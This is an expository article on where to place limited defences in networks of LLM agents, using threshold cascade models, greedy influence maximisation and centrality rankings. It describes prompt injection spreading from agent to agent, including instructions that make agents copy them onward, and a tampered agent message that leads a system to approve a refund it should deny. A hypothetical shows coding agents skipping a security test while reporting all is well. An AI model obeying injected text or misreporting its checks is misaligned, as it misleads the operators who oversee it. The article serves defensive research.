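# Choosing which AI agents to harden when unsafe behaviour spreads by threshold cascades

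## A network of AI agents, a spreading behaviour and a limited budget

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task by sending each other messages. Each agent is typically a large language model with its own role, instructions and tools. For example, one agent might search the web while another writes code. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, counts a system as multi-agent if it has two or more participants and what one produces can influence another, whether by message, through stored data they share, in a joint decision or when one hands a task to another. Participants that run on the same underlying model still count separately.

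Interaction makes such systems useful, but it also lets unsafe behaviour spread. An instruction that an attacker hides in a web page can reach the agent that reads the page, then the agents that rely on that agent's report. Bad working habits can spread in a similar way. The operator can protect agents against this, but protecting each one uses part of the budget, which may not cover every agent in a large deployment.

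Marketers face a similar-looking problem when they have a few free samples and want to give them to the people whose adoption will lead the most others to adopt. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) formulated this as a precise optimisation problem, and a large literature on finding the best spreaders followed. An operator might use those methods to find and protect the agents that would spread unsafe behaviour furthest. Whether that works depends on how the behaviour spreads and how protection affects it.

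### The operator's decision

In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) describe an operator who can put security checks on the channels between agents but cannot check every message equally. The operator must choose which channels to prioritise before seeing how any attack turns out. An operator who protects whole agents instead of channels faces the same decision. Most research on defences is about how to recognise or block an attack. Yang and colleagues describe the work on where to put limited defences as a small, emerging literature and cite four papers on it, including *MESA*.

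In a deployment graph, the nodes are the agents and the directed edges are the channels on which one agent's output reaches another. Li and colleagues point out that the configuration files of common agent frameworks declare this graph, so the operator has it before the system runs. This puts the operator in a better position than a marketer, who usually has to guess who listens to whom. But the graph shows only which messages agents could send. Which messages matter to the result depends on the task and on routing decisions the system makes as it runs.

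Much less is known about the attack. Harmful content can enter through a user's request or through a poisoned web page or document that a tool returns. An attacker may also control one of the agents or tamper with messages in transit. The entry point is the agent where unsafe behaviour first appears, and the operator usually cannot predict which agent that will be. It is also unsafe to treat the entry point as a random draw. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the graph, the agents' roles and the kinds of task they handle. This seems the right assumption for planning, since a defence that works only while its layout stays secret is weak.

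The budget limits how many agents or channels the operator can protect, or the total cost of protecting them. Even a modest budget leaves many options, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten agents out of a hundred. Scoring the agents one at a time and protecting the top ten avoids comparing all these sets, but it can waste protection because two agents on the same path may each score highly when protecting either one would have been enough.

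### How one agent's output becomes another's input

When one agent sends a message to another, the message joins the text that the receiving agent's language model reads before producing its next output. That text also includes the operator's instructions and the task description, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the operator's words as instructions and the other agent's words only as information. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the failure as a message becoming an unverified control signal when it should be a bounded contribution to the receiver's work. Agents also forward and summarise messages and store them in shared memory, so a message can keep having effects well beyond its first receiver.

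*MESA* describes a customer-service system in which changing one agent's message can change the final decision. Five agents handle refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. Each sees only the records its role requires, so the supervisor agent depends on what the database agent reports. In one example, Li and colleagues rewrite the database agent's message, and the system approves a request it would correctly have denied, although every other agent does its ordinary job with the information it receives.

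Injected instructions can spread this way, and so can unsafe norms or beliefs that agents pick up from each other. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) defines prompt injection as embedding malicious instructions in the text that a language model receives, to make it do something unintended. If the instructions include an order to copy them into outgoing messages, an agent that obeys will pass them on. As an example of an unsafe norm, suppose several coding agents start to skip a slow security test and report that all is well. Other agents that read those reports may come to treat skipping the test as normal, though no message told them to skip it.

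The difference matters for defence because a filter can look for the text of an injected instruction, while a norm may leave no such text. Yang and colleagues cite work in which individually truthful reports lead a group of agents to a false belief. A filter that examines messages one by one would find no false statement in those reports. They also find much less direct evidence for norms than for injected instructions. It is still unclear when influence from other agents changes an agent's goals persistently and when it only changes behaviour temporarily.

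### Hardening, monitoring and isolation

Hardening an agent means changing it so that it is less likely to adopt the unsafe behaviour. The operator might use a model trained to resist injected instructions, or to rank the operator's instructions above anything that arrives from elsewhere. Perfect hardening, in which the agent never adopts the behaviour, is an idealisation that is useful for calculation. Real hardening often makes an agent less competent, since a cautious agent refuses some legitimate requests along with the malicious ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email and online banking, on which defences that made agents less vulnerable also made them worse at completing the tasks.

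Monitoring an agent means inspecting its messages or actions and stopping the unsafe ones, without changing the agent itself. For example, a monitor might check a message's claims against the receiver's other evidence and replace the message with a neutral placeholder if they disagree. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that an attacker can fully control an agent while the usual measures of system health stay normal. The monitor therefore has to read the content, which typically means running another model on every message. This adds computation and delay, and each false alarm blocks a message that another agent needed.

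In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe approval fatigue among human reviewers. A workflow of five agents can turn one operation into five requests for approval, and reviewers who face too many requests start to approve them without looking. The three authors identified this risk through threat modelling and did not measure how often it occurs, but the mechanism is plausible enough to give the operator a reason to ask for fewer approvals in better-chosen places.

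Isolation limits what can pass between an agent and the rest of the system. The operator can run an agent in a sandbox, give it access only to the tools and data its role needs, or cut a channel altogether. The main advantage is that nobody has to recognise an attack, but isolation can also block communication the system needs. In *MESA*, Li and colleagues identify dangerous channels partly by how much accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when they remove each channel. If that signal is a good one, the channels an operator would most like to cut are often the ones the system most needs. Isolation that leaves a channel open also does little to stop a harmful message that looks like ordinary content.

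These protections act on different parts of the graph. Hardening changes a node, and cutting a channel removes an edge. Monitoring acts on a node's output without changing the node, so a monitored agent may adopt the unsafe behaviour while its receivers stay safe. An operator who counts compromised agents will therefore get different totals from hardening an agent and from monitoring it, even if both stop the spread at the same place.

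### Thresholds

The idea that behaviour spreads by thresholds comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) considered choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person does. For example, a person with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, and a person with a threshold of 80 will join once 80 others have.

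Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. Now replace the person with threshold 1 by another with threshold 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A cascade can reach all N members only if, at every level L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. The altered crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

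For an operator, the replacement is an act of hardening. It made one person slightly harder to recruit, and 99 people stayed out of the riot. The choice of person mattered. If the person with a threshold of 50 had been raised to 51 instead, the cascade would have stopped only after 50 people had joined. Only the thresholds identify the right person to harden, because everyone in the square can see everyone else and all 100 therefore occupy the same position in the network. A method that ranks people by network position alone has no basis for choosing between them.

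Granovetter found similar jumps when thresholds were not perfectly evenly spaced. In one example, 100 people have normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation grows, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2, even though the mean has not changed. In another, crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, and in about half of them at most one person riots. So an incident that died out after one agent is poor evidence that the remaining agents are robust. One slightly more susceptible agent may have been enough to cause a full cascade.

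This extreme sensitivity depends partly on thresholds being exact. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the sharp rule with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as participation approaches and passes the threshold, and they let people drop out again. A small amount of this noise removed most of the unpredictability, but noise could also start a cascade in a group with no instigator. Language models usually sample their output randomly, so similar noise seems likely among agents, and a single gap in the thresholds may not reliably stop a cascade.

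The crowd and the deployment also differ in where their thresholds come from. Granovetter assumed rational people whose thresholds follow from weighing the benefits of rioting against the risk of arrest. An agent's adoption threshold only summarises how the agent behaves when more or fewer of its senders have adopted, without assuming any such reasoning. Whether agents have stable thresholds at all has to be measured.

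### Two models of a cascade

In the square everyone counts equally, but Granovetter also worked out what happens when friends count double. If 48 people in a crowd have joined and 52 have not, a person with a threshold of 50% stays out under an equal count. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, counting each friend twice gives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

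The linear threshold model makes these weights part of a network. In the form that Kempe and colleagues gave it, each channel from a sender u to a receiver v has a weight w(u,v), and the weights coming into any one receiver add up to at most 1. Each agent v has a threshold θ(v) between 0 and 1. Some agents, the seed set, have adopted at the start. At every step, an agent that has not yet adopted looks at its senders and adopts if

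Σ w(u,v) ≥ θ(v), where the sum runs over the senders u that have already adopted.

An agent with four senders, each of weight 1/4, and a threshold of 0.6 adopts the behaviour once three of them have. Agents never revert after adopting it, and the cascade stops when a step brings no new adopters. The spread is the expected number of agents that have adopted the behaviour when the cascade stops.

Kempe and colleagues draw each threshold uniformly at random from 0 to 1. The random draw represents the modeller's ignorance of people's dispositions, and the spread is then an average over all possible thresholds. Other researchers fix all thresholds at a known value such as 1/2. Whether thresholds are random or fixed affects how well an algorithm can choose the seed set.

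The rule that agents never revert is also somewhat doubtful. An agent that starts each task with a clean memory might well drop an injected instruction when the task ends. But Yang and colleagues stress that harmful influence can remain in shared memory, files and newly created agents after the operator has removed its source. The rule is reasonable for a single task or a deployment with persistent memory, but over a long period with regular resets it overstates how severe cascades are.

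In the independent cascade model, an agent u that adopts the behaviour gets one chance to convert each receiver v that has not yet adopted. It succeeds with a set probability p(u,v), whatever has happened before, so influence does not accumulate. A receiver with several adopting senders can be converted by any one of them.

The two models rest on the distinction between simple and complex contagion that Centola and Macy (2007) drew in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, can spread through contact with a single source. A complex contagion needs reinforcement from two or more sources, as when people believe a strange story only after hearing it from different friends. The distinction depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. If each exposure to a disease infects with probability P, then E exposures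 infect with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E. With P at 0.1, ten contacts with the same carrier give a 65% chance of infection, but this is still a simple contagion because all ten exposures came from one source. If a contagion needs two sources, ten messages from one sender will not spread it.

The independent cascade model describes simple contagion. The linear threshold model can describe both simple and complex contagion, depending on the weights and thresholds. For example, an agent with four equally weighted senders adopts the behaviour after one of them does if its threshold is 0.2, but only after three do if its threshold is 0.6.

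Which agents an operator should protect depends on which kind of spread is at work. Suppose two teams of agents are joined by one channel. If an injected instruction spreads by single messages, the agent at the end of that channel is an obvious candidate for protection. A norm that needs two sources would not cross the channel, so protecting that agent for its position as a bridge would waste part of the budget. Centola and Macy found the corresponding effect in social networks, where the long-range ties that speed up a simple contagion can hold back a complex one as thresholds rise.

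### An example network

A software team of eight agents is enough to show how the methods differ. Outside content enters through Intake (I), which reads users' requests, and Browser (B), which fetches web pages. The operator cannot protect these two, because both have to read whatever arrives. That leaves six candidates for protection.

| Agent | Task | Receives from | Weight of each sender | Sends to |
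|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake (I) | reads users' requests | outside | – | P |
| Browser (B) | fetches web pages | outside | – | R |
| Retriever (R) | picks out relevant passages | B | 1 | P, W |
| Planner (P) | divides up the work | I, R | 1/2 | C, T, W |
| Coder (C) | writes the program | P | 1 | T, D |
| Tester (T) | checks the program | P, C | 1/2 | D |
| Writer (W) | writes the documentation | P, R | 1/2 | D |
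| Deployer (D) | releases the result | C, T, W | 1/3 | – |

Each incoming weight is 1 divided by the receiver's number of senders, so the weights into every agent that has senders add up to 1. A hardened agent still sends ordinary messages and keeps its weight. Equal weights are convenient, but in a real team the Tester might depend far more on the Coder's program than on the Planner's outline, and the graph alone would not show this.

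The network has no loops, unlike deployments where agents debate or send work back for revision, but some of its routes overlap. The Writer receives messages from the Planner and the Retriever, and the Planner also receives messages from the Retriever, so the Writer may get the same text from the same web page twice. Both cascade models still count the Planner and the Retriever as two senders.

Spread also counts every agent equally, even though the Deployer is the only one that releases work to the outside world. The Deployer sends nothing to the other agents, so it can never pass unsafe behaviour on to them, but an operator who cares most about what gets released could give it a larger value than the rest. Kempe and colleagues allow for such values in their version of the problem.

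## How a threshold cascade runs and why greedy seed selection works

An attacker who can plant an unsafe behaviour in two of the software team's eight agents, and wants as many agents as possible to adopt it, could try all 28 pairs. Trying every set is impractical when choosing ten agents from a hundred. The general task is to find, for a given network, its weights and a number k, the set S of k seeds with the largest spread, σ(S). Kempe and colleagues called this the influence maximisation problem.

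Researchers proved the guarantees below for someone who picks seeds, not for an operator who protects agents.

### Running the cascade by hand

Suppose the Browser is the only seed and every threshold is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Only the Browser influences the Retriever, with weight 1, and no threshold exceeds 1, so the Retriever always adopts. The Planner gives half its weight to the Retriever and half to Intake, which has not adopted. The Planner therefore adopts if its threshold is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2. Only the Planner influences the Coder, which adopts exactly when the Planner does. The Planner and the Coder both influence the Tester, and since they adopt together or not at all, the Tester also adopts with probability 1/2.

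The Writer already has half its weight from the Retriever. If the Planner adopts too, the Writer is certain to adopt. Otherwise, it adopts with probability 1/2. Its overall probability of adopting is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

Once the Deployer's senders have either adopted or not, its chance of adopting is the total weight of those that have adopted. Its overall probability of adopting is therefore the weighted average of its senders' probabilities, (1/2 + 1/2 + 3/4)/3 = 7/12. In a network without loops, this shortcut works for every agent outside the seed set, provided each sender's probability is calculated before its receivers'.

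The probabilities, including 1 for the Browser itself, add up to a spread of 29/6, or about 4.83. The same calculation for each other agent as the only seed gives 4.33 for the Planner, 3.83 for the Retriever, 3.17 for Intake, 2 for the Coder and below 2 for each of the remaining three.

Half the time, the Planner adopts and the cascade captures seven agents. A quarter of the time it stops at two, the Browser and the Retriever, and in the remaining quarter it captures three or four. It never ends at five or six, so the average of 4.83 is not a typical outcome.

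### Why the best seeds are hard to find

Influence maximisation is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Kempe and colleagues prove this with the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some k nodes of a network touch every edge. They treat any such network as an influence network in which influence runs both ways along each edge and every node weights its neighbours equally.

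If k nodes touch every edge, seeding them gives a spread of exactly n, the number of nodes. Every other node has all its neighbours in the seed set, so its adopting neighbours have a total weight of 1 and it adopts whatever its threshold. If some edge has neither end in the seed set, both ends may have thresholds so high that each needs the other to adopt first. Neither then adopts, and because this can happen, the spread is below n. A method that always found the best k seeds could therefore also solve every vertex cover problem.

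The proof concerns the worst case over all possible networks. An operator choosing three seeds from twenty agents can simply compare all 1,140 possible sets. For larger deployments, the result rules out a fast method that always finds the best set, so the natural next step is to look for a fast method that always comes close.

### The live-edge picture

Kempe and colleagues redescribed the cascade to show that such a method exists. In their version, each agent v keeps at most one incoming channel before anything spreads. It keeps the channel from sender u with probability w(u,v), and keeps none with any remaining probability. The kept channels are live and the others are blocked. An agent adopts if a path of live channels leads to it from a seed.

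In the software team, only the Planner, Tester, Writer and Deployer have more than one sender, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 equally likely pictures. In one, the Planner keeps the Retriever, the Tester keeps the Coder, the Writer keeps the Retriever and the Deployer keeps the Writer. The Browser then reaches everyone except Intake, which makes seven agents. In another, the Planner keeps Intake, the Tester keeps the Planner, the Writer keeps the Retriever and the Deployer keeps the Tester, so the Browser reaches only the Retriever and the Writer. The counts for all 24 pictures add up to 116, so the average is 116/24, the same 4.83 as before.

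The two descriptions agree because they give an agent the same probability of adopting. If the senders that have adopted have total weight s, a uniform threshold is at or below s with probability s, and the agent's live channel comes from one of those senders with probability s too.

The threshold process and the live-edge picture must also give the same probabilities as more senders adopt. Suppose the Coder has adopted and the Deployer has not. The Deployer's threshold is then equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1. If the Tester now adopts, the total weight rises to 2/3, and the Deployer adopts with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. In the live-edge picture, the Deployer did not keep the Coder's channel, so it is equally likely to have kept the Tester's or the Writer's, and the probability that it adopts is again 1/2. Kempe and colleagues make this argument step by step for every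 network, including those with loops.

The argument depends on averaging over thresholds, because the threshold process and the live-edge picture agree only in their probabilities. A particular set of thresholds does not correspond to a particular live-edge picture.

The independent cascade model is simpler to picture. Each channel is live with its own probability p(u,v), independently of the others, as if we had tossed a weighted coin for each one before the cascade began. An agent may have several live channels, but it still adopts exactly when a live path reaches it.

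### Diminishing returns

In any single live-edge picture, each seed reaches a fixed set of agents, and a seed set captures everything that at least one of its members reaches. A new seed contributes only the agents that the others miss. The larger the existing seed set, the fewer of those there can be. In symbols, whenever S is contained in T and v is an agent outside T,

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

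This is submodularity. It holds in every picture, and the spread is an average over pictures, so it holds for the spread as well.

In the example, the Retriever has a spread of 3.83 alone but adds nothing once the Browser is a seed, because the Browser always captures it. The Planner's contribution falls from 4.33 to 2.17. Intake still adds its full 3.17. Its spread never overlaps with the Browser's, because each agent keeps only one channel and no live path can lead back to both.

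The greedy algorithm accounts for this overlap. It starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the agent that increases the spread most. With two seeds to choose, it picks the Browser and then Intake, which together capture all eight agents. Ranking the agents by individual spread would select the Browser and the Planner, which together capture seven.

Submodularity limits how far greedy selection can fall short of the optimum. Let OPT be the spread of the best k seeds, and let σ(S) be the spread of the seeds chosen so far, S. Adding all k of the best seeds to S would raise the spread to at least OPT, a gain of at least OPT − σ(S). Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of these seeds to S separately sum to at least this much. At least one of them would therefore add at least (OPT − σ(S))/k, and the greedy choice adds at least as much as that seed.

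So each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is 25% for two seeds and about 35% for ten. It never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of OPT, so greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible spread. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this bound in 1978 for every submodular function that is never negative and never falls when an element is added. Kempe and colleagues later showed that spread is such a function. They also showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio for the independent cascade model unless P = NP.

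### Estimating the spread, and a test on a real network

The greedy algorithm requires the spread of each set it considers. The shortcut used for the Deployer fails when the network has loops, because an agent's probability would then depend partly on itself. Computing spread exactly in general is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem. A planner can instead estimate spread by simulating the cascade many times, with new thresholds each time, and averaging the results. More simulations make the estimates more accurate, so the guarantee drops only to 1 − 1/e − ε, where ε can be made as small as the planner wants.

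Choosing ten seeds from a hundred agents greedily means estimating the spread of 955 sets instead of 17 trillion. Submodularity can reduce the work further. As Kempe and colleagues recount in the 2015 journal version of their paper, Leskovec and others noticed that an agent's contribution can only shrink as seeds are added. An agent can therefore be skipped in the current round if its contribution in an earlier round was smaller than the best found so far in this one.

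Kempe and colleagues tested greedy selection on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers, with larger weights for pairs who had written more together. They estimated the spread from each seed set using 10,000 simulations and found the estimates about as good as those from 300,000. In the linear threshold model, greedy selection achieved about 18% more spread than choosing the physicists with the most co-authorship links, and over 40% more than choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Both rankings did worse because many of the highest-ranked physicists were close to each other and reached the same people.

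The gap depends on the model. In an independent cascade with a 10% chance per joint paper, one well-chosen seed reached almost a quarter of the network. Most of the other highly ranked physicists were already within its reach, and beyond twelve seeds, choosing at random did better than either ranking. The experiment gives little evidence of how close greedy selection comes to the optimum, which nobody could compute for a network of this size. Its weights also came from a formula, not from observed influence. Still, it is good evidence that overlap matters. VoteRank and some other rankings are designed to account for overlap without running simulations.

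The guarantee extends to some cases where seeding can fail. The basic version assumes that seeding always works, whatever the seed's own threshold. But *Whom to befriend to influence people* (Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues, 2016) points out that influential people may be the hardest to persuade, and an attacker's injected instruction can likewise fail. Kempe and colleagues allow for actions that only raise the chance that an agent adopts the behaviour at the start. If further effort on an agent has diminishing returns, a version of greedy selection can still guarantee a spread arbitrarily close to 63% of the maximum.

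Another version of the model lets agents drop the behaviour and draw a new threshold at every step. Making one copy of the network for each time step, with channels running from each copy to the next, turns this version back into the ordinary problem. The quantity to maximise is then the total number of steps that agents spend in the adopted state. If a deployment's agents reset often, this version would suit it better than the rule that agents never revert.

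### When the thresholds are known

Suppose every agent in the software team has a threshold of 0.5. With the Browser as the seed, the Retriever adopts. Half the incoming weight of the Planner and the Writer then comes from agents that have adopted, which is enough for both to adopt too. The Coder, Tester and Deployer follow, bringing the cascade to seven agents. If every threshold is 0.6 instead, the Retriever still adopts, but half the weight is no longer enough for the Planner or the Writer, so the cascade stops at two agents.

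| Seed | Random thresholds (average) | All thresholds 0.5 | All thresholds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 4.83 | 7 | 2 |
| Planner | 4.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Retriever | 3.83 | 6 | 1 |
| Intake | 3.17 | 6 | 1 |

Raising the threshold changes the ranking of the seeds as well as the sizes of their cascades. The Planner is the weakest of the four seeds at a threshold of 0.5 but the strongest at 0.6, where it still captures the Coder, the Tester and the Deployer.

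At 0.6, returns no longer diminish. Seeding Intake alone captures only Intake, but adding it to the Browser raises the number of captured agents from two to eight. Greedy selection misses this pair because it picks the Planner first and then the Browser, which captures seven in total.

Greedy selection loses only one agent here, but the loss can be much larger in a bigger network. Suppose we add a thousand agents that each give weight 1/2 to the Browser and 1/2 to Intake, and that influence no other agent. With all thresholds at 0.6, the Browser and Intake together capture 1,008 agents. Greedy selection still picks the Planner first, because neither the Browser nor Intake captures many agents alone, and it still ends with seven. If we instead average over random thresholds, the Browser and Intake each capture about half of the extra agents alone, and greedy selection finds the best pair.

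A better algorithm would find the pair in this network, but no efficient algorithm can avoid the problem in every network. Kempe and colleagues build a network that contains a hard covering puzzle. A solution is a set of k seeds that together capture every agent in a certain group, and a vast number of other agents adopt only once the whole group has. The best seeds therefore capture nearly everything if the puzzle has a solution and very little if it doesn't. An algorithm that reliably came anywhere near the best spread would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution.

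For general adoption rules, guaranteeing a spread within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best is NP-hard for every ε above 0, where n is the number of agents. An arbitrary choice of seeds is already within a factor of n, because it captures at least one agent and no choice captures more than n. The best possible guarantee is therefore hardly better than that of an arbitrary choice.

The problem does not get easier when thresholds are simple. *Parameterized Approximability of Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Networks* (Bazgan, Chopin and colleagues, 2013) proves the same bound for networks in which every agent adopts once half its neighbours have, and for networks in which no agent needs more than two adopting neighbours. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the bound holds even for algorithms whose running time may grow arbitrarily fast with the number of seeds, so the problem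 stays hard when an attacker can seed only a few agents.

An operator might instead ask how few agents an attacker would have to compromise to take over the whole deployment. This is the target set selection problem, and Chen proved that it is also hard to approximate when thresholds are known. *On Approximating Target Set Selection* (Charikar, Naamad and Wirth, 2016) states that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) n) of the smallest, even when every threshold is 2, unless all NP problems have nearly efficient algorithms. As n grows, this factor exceeds any power of log n but stays below any fixed power of n. The paper raises the factor to n^(1/2−ε), assuming the unproven conjecture that unusually dense clusters hidden in random networks are hard to detect.

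These are again worst cases, and deployments may be much easier. Cordasco and colleagues note that efficient algorithms solve target set selection exactly on trees and on networks that are close to trees. A coordinator, its workers and each worker's own helpers form a tree as long as the helpers don't communicate with each other.

Schoenebeck and Tao (2017), in *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, asked whether realistic network structure removes the difficulty. They found that the n^(1−ε) bound still holds in networks of communities nested inside larger communities. When influence between communities ran only one way, however, they could find the best seeds efficiently. Their networks are stylised, but the result gives some hope for deployments where teams pass work forward and seldom send it back.

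### A general test for diminishing returns

Whether spread is submodular depends on how each agent responds to its senders. Let f_v(S) be the probability that agent v has adopted once the senders in S have adopted. *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) proved a conjecture by Kempe and colleagues that spread is submodular if, for every agent, f_v is submodular and never falls when another sender adopts. Under these conditions, greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee.

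When only the number of adopting senders matters, f_v is the response curve f(m,k), which passes the test if each further sender adds no more to the probability of adoption than the one before. In the linear threshold model with equal weights and random thresholds, the curve is m/k, so every sender adds the same amount and the model passes. In the independent cascade model with a 30% chance per sender, the probability is 30% for one sender, 51% for two and about 66% for three. Each sender adds less than the one before, so this model also passes. An agent fails the test if it never adopts after one sender but always adopts after two, because the second sender adds more than the first.

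The live-edge picture cannot prove the general result, since some functions that pass the test have no equivalent picture. Mossel and Roch instead compare four cascades, which start from seed sets A and B, from their overlap and from their union. They link the random thresholds so that whatever the overlap captures, A and B both capture, and whatever the union captures, A or B captures. Counting agents then gives

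σ(A) + σ(B) ≥ σ(A ∩ B) + σ(A ∪ B),

which is another way to define submodularity. Using identical thresholds in all four cascades secures the first condition but not the second. In the last stage of the comparison, Mossel and Roch therefore mirror the remaining thresholds in two of the cascades, so that high values become low and low values high. A mirrored uniform threshold is still uniform, so each cascade keeps its own probabilities.

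The test extends to thresholds that are not uniformly distributed. If an agent compares the total weight of its adopting senders with a threshold, and F(x) is the probability that the threshold is at most x, then F applied to that weight must be submodular. A fixed threshold makes F jump from 0 to 1 at a single point. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the Planner passes the test because either of its two senders is enough to make it adopt, and the second adds nothing. The Deployer fails because it adopts only after two of its three senders have. Starting from the Tester or the Writer alone, the behaviour spreads to no other agent, but starting from both, it spreads to the Deployer.

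For weighted sums, a distribution passes if higher thresholds are never more likely than lower ones. A bell-shaped distribution, like the one in Granovetter's crowd with a mean of 25, generally fails because, below the peak, each further adopter recruits more people than the last. This acceleration is also how such a crowd can jump from a few rioters to nearly everyone.

Mossel and Roch show that for any function that fails the test, there is a network in which spread is not submodular, though it can still be submodular in other networks. Schoenebeck and Tao considered agents for which the second adopting sender has more effect than the first, and later ones have less and less. They cite studies that found this pattern in online communities, viral marketing and Twitter. Even if the second sender has only slightly more effect than the first, it is NP-hard to guarantee a spread within a factor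 of a certain power of n of the largest possible, where the power depends on the response curve.

Spreading seeds out usually works better when returns diminish, but seeds may need to be close together when agents need reinforcement. Measurements are needed to determine which case applies to language-model agents.

### What the random thresholds stand for

Kempe and colleagues draw thresholds at random because the planner does not know them and because fixed thresholds make the problem intractable. Neither reason is based on observing how people or agents behave.

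The 63% guarantee applies only to the average over possible thresholds. Each agent may still have a definite threshold, so the chosen seeds may achieve less than 63% of the best possible result in the actual deployment. For example, the Browser is the best single seed on average, but if every threshold is 0.6, it captures half as many agents as the Planner.

The random draw could also describe behaviour, with each agent in effect drawing a new threshold for every task. This could be tested, because an agent with four equally weighted senders would then adopt a quarter of the time when one of them had adopted, half the time when two had, and so on, with the rate rising linearly.

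The uniform draw represents ignorance about the agents' thresholds, but it also assumes that the thresholds are independent, so that learning one gives no information about the others. An operator whose agents all run on the same language model has reason to doubt this. If one agent resists a single sender, the others probably do too, and the table's columns with a common threshold may be more accurate than the column of averages.

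Greedy selection loses its guarantee when the planner measures the thresholds, but measuring them cannot make the planner's best available choice worse. The planner can run greedy selection twice, once with the known thresholds and once with random ones, simulate both seed sets under the known thresholds, and keep the better one. In the network with a thousand extra agents, this would replace a set that captures seven agents with one that captures all 1,008.

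## VoteRank and other centrality rankings

Choosing ten seeds from a hundred agents by greedy selection takes 9.55 million simulated cascades, at the 10,000 per estimate that Kempe and colleagues used. That is feasible, but social networks can have millions of nodes. In *Identifying a set of influential spreaders in complex networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report that even a method designed to be much faster than greedy selection took 28 minutes to find 30 nodes in a network of 1,589. A centrality ranking needs no simulations, because it scores each node from the network alone.

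Speed is a weaker reason for using rankings than it was. *Highly Scalable Influence Maximization* (2026) tests a fast way of estimating how much each node would add to the spread. This method achieved more spread than a ranking by weighted degree in 212 of 263 configurations, and took less time in 230. Most deployments are also small enough for greedy selection. The better reason is that an operator can compute a ranking from the configuration files without knowing the thresholds or measuring how the agents respond to each other. But this also means the ranking stays the same when the thresholds change, even though the best seed can change, as it did in the software team.

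### What the common rankings measure

*Zoo of Centralities* (Shvydun, 2025) catalogues more than 300 ways to score the nodes of a network. The best known include degree, betweenness, PageRank and k-shell.

Degree is the number of channels an agent has. In a directed network, we can count its senders and receivers separately. Betweenness counts how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. When several paths are equally short, each counts as an equal fraction. PageRank is the share of time a walker would spend at an agent if it moved at random along the channels and occasionally jumped to an agent chosen at random. K-shell decomposition removes agents with only one remaining channel until there are no such agents left, then those with two or fewer, and so on. The agents that remain longest form the core.

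These are the scores of the six agents that the operator of the software team can protect:

| Agent | Channels | Receivers | Betweenness | PageRank | k-shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 5 | 3 | 8 | 20% | 2 |
| Retriever | 3 | 2 | 5 | 17% | 2 |
| Coder | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 2 |
| Writer | 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 7% | 2 |
| Tester | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 7% | 2 |
| Deployer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 2 |

Betweenness here follows the direction of the channels. The PageRank walker moves backwards, from receivers to senders, and jumps 15% of the time. A forward walk would rank the Deployer first, because everything in the team flows towards it. The k-shell and the plain channel count ignore direction. The k-shell gives all six agents the same score, and the channel count ties the Deployer with the Retriever, although the Deployer sends nothing.

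A plain channel count ignores direction, which is a particular problem under thresholds because it adds together channels with opposite effects. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) notes that when nodes adopt after a certain fraction of their neighbours have, highly connected nodes are harder for any single neighbour to convert. An agent is therefore harder to convert if many others send it messages, but more dangerous once converted if it sends messages to many others.

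All four measures also score agents one at a time, so the top-ranked agents may reach the same receivers. This affects k-shell most, because the nodes in a network's core tend to be neighbours. Zhang and colleagues skipped any node next to one they had already chosen, and found that k-shell's seeds then spread much further.

### The VoteRank algorithm

Zhang and colleagues designed VoteRank to build this spacing into the ranking. It works as follows:

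1. Give every node a voting ability of 1.
2. Let each node vote for all its neighbours. Each neighbour receives the voter's full ability, and a node's score is the total it receives.
3. Elect the node with the highest score. It stops voting and cannot win again.
4. Lower the voting ability of each of its neighbours by 1 divided by the network's mean degree, but never below 0.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are enough nodes.

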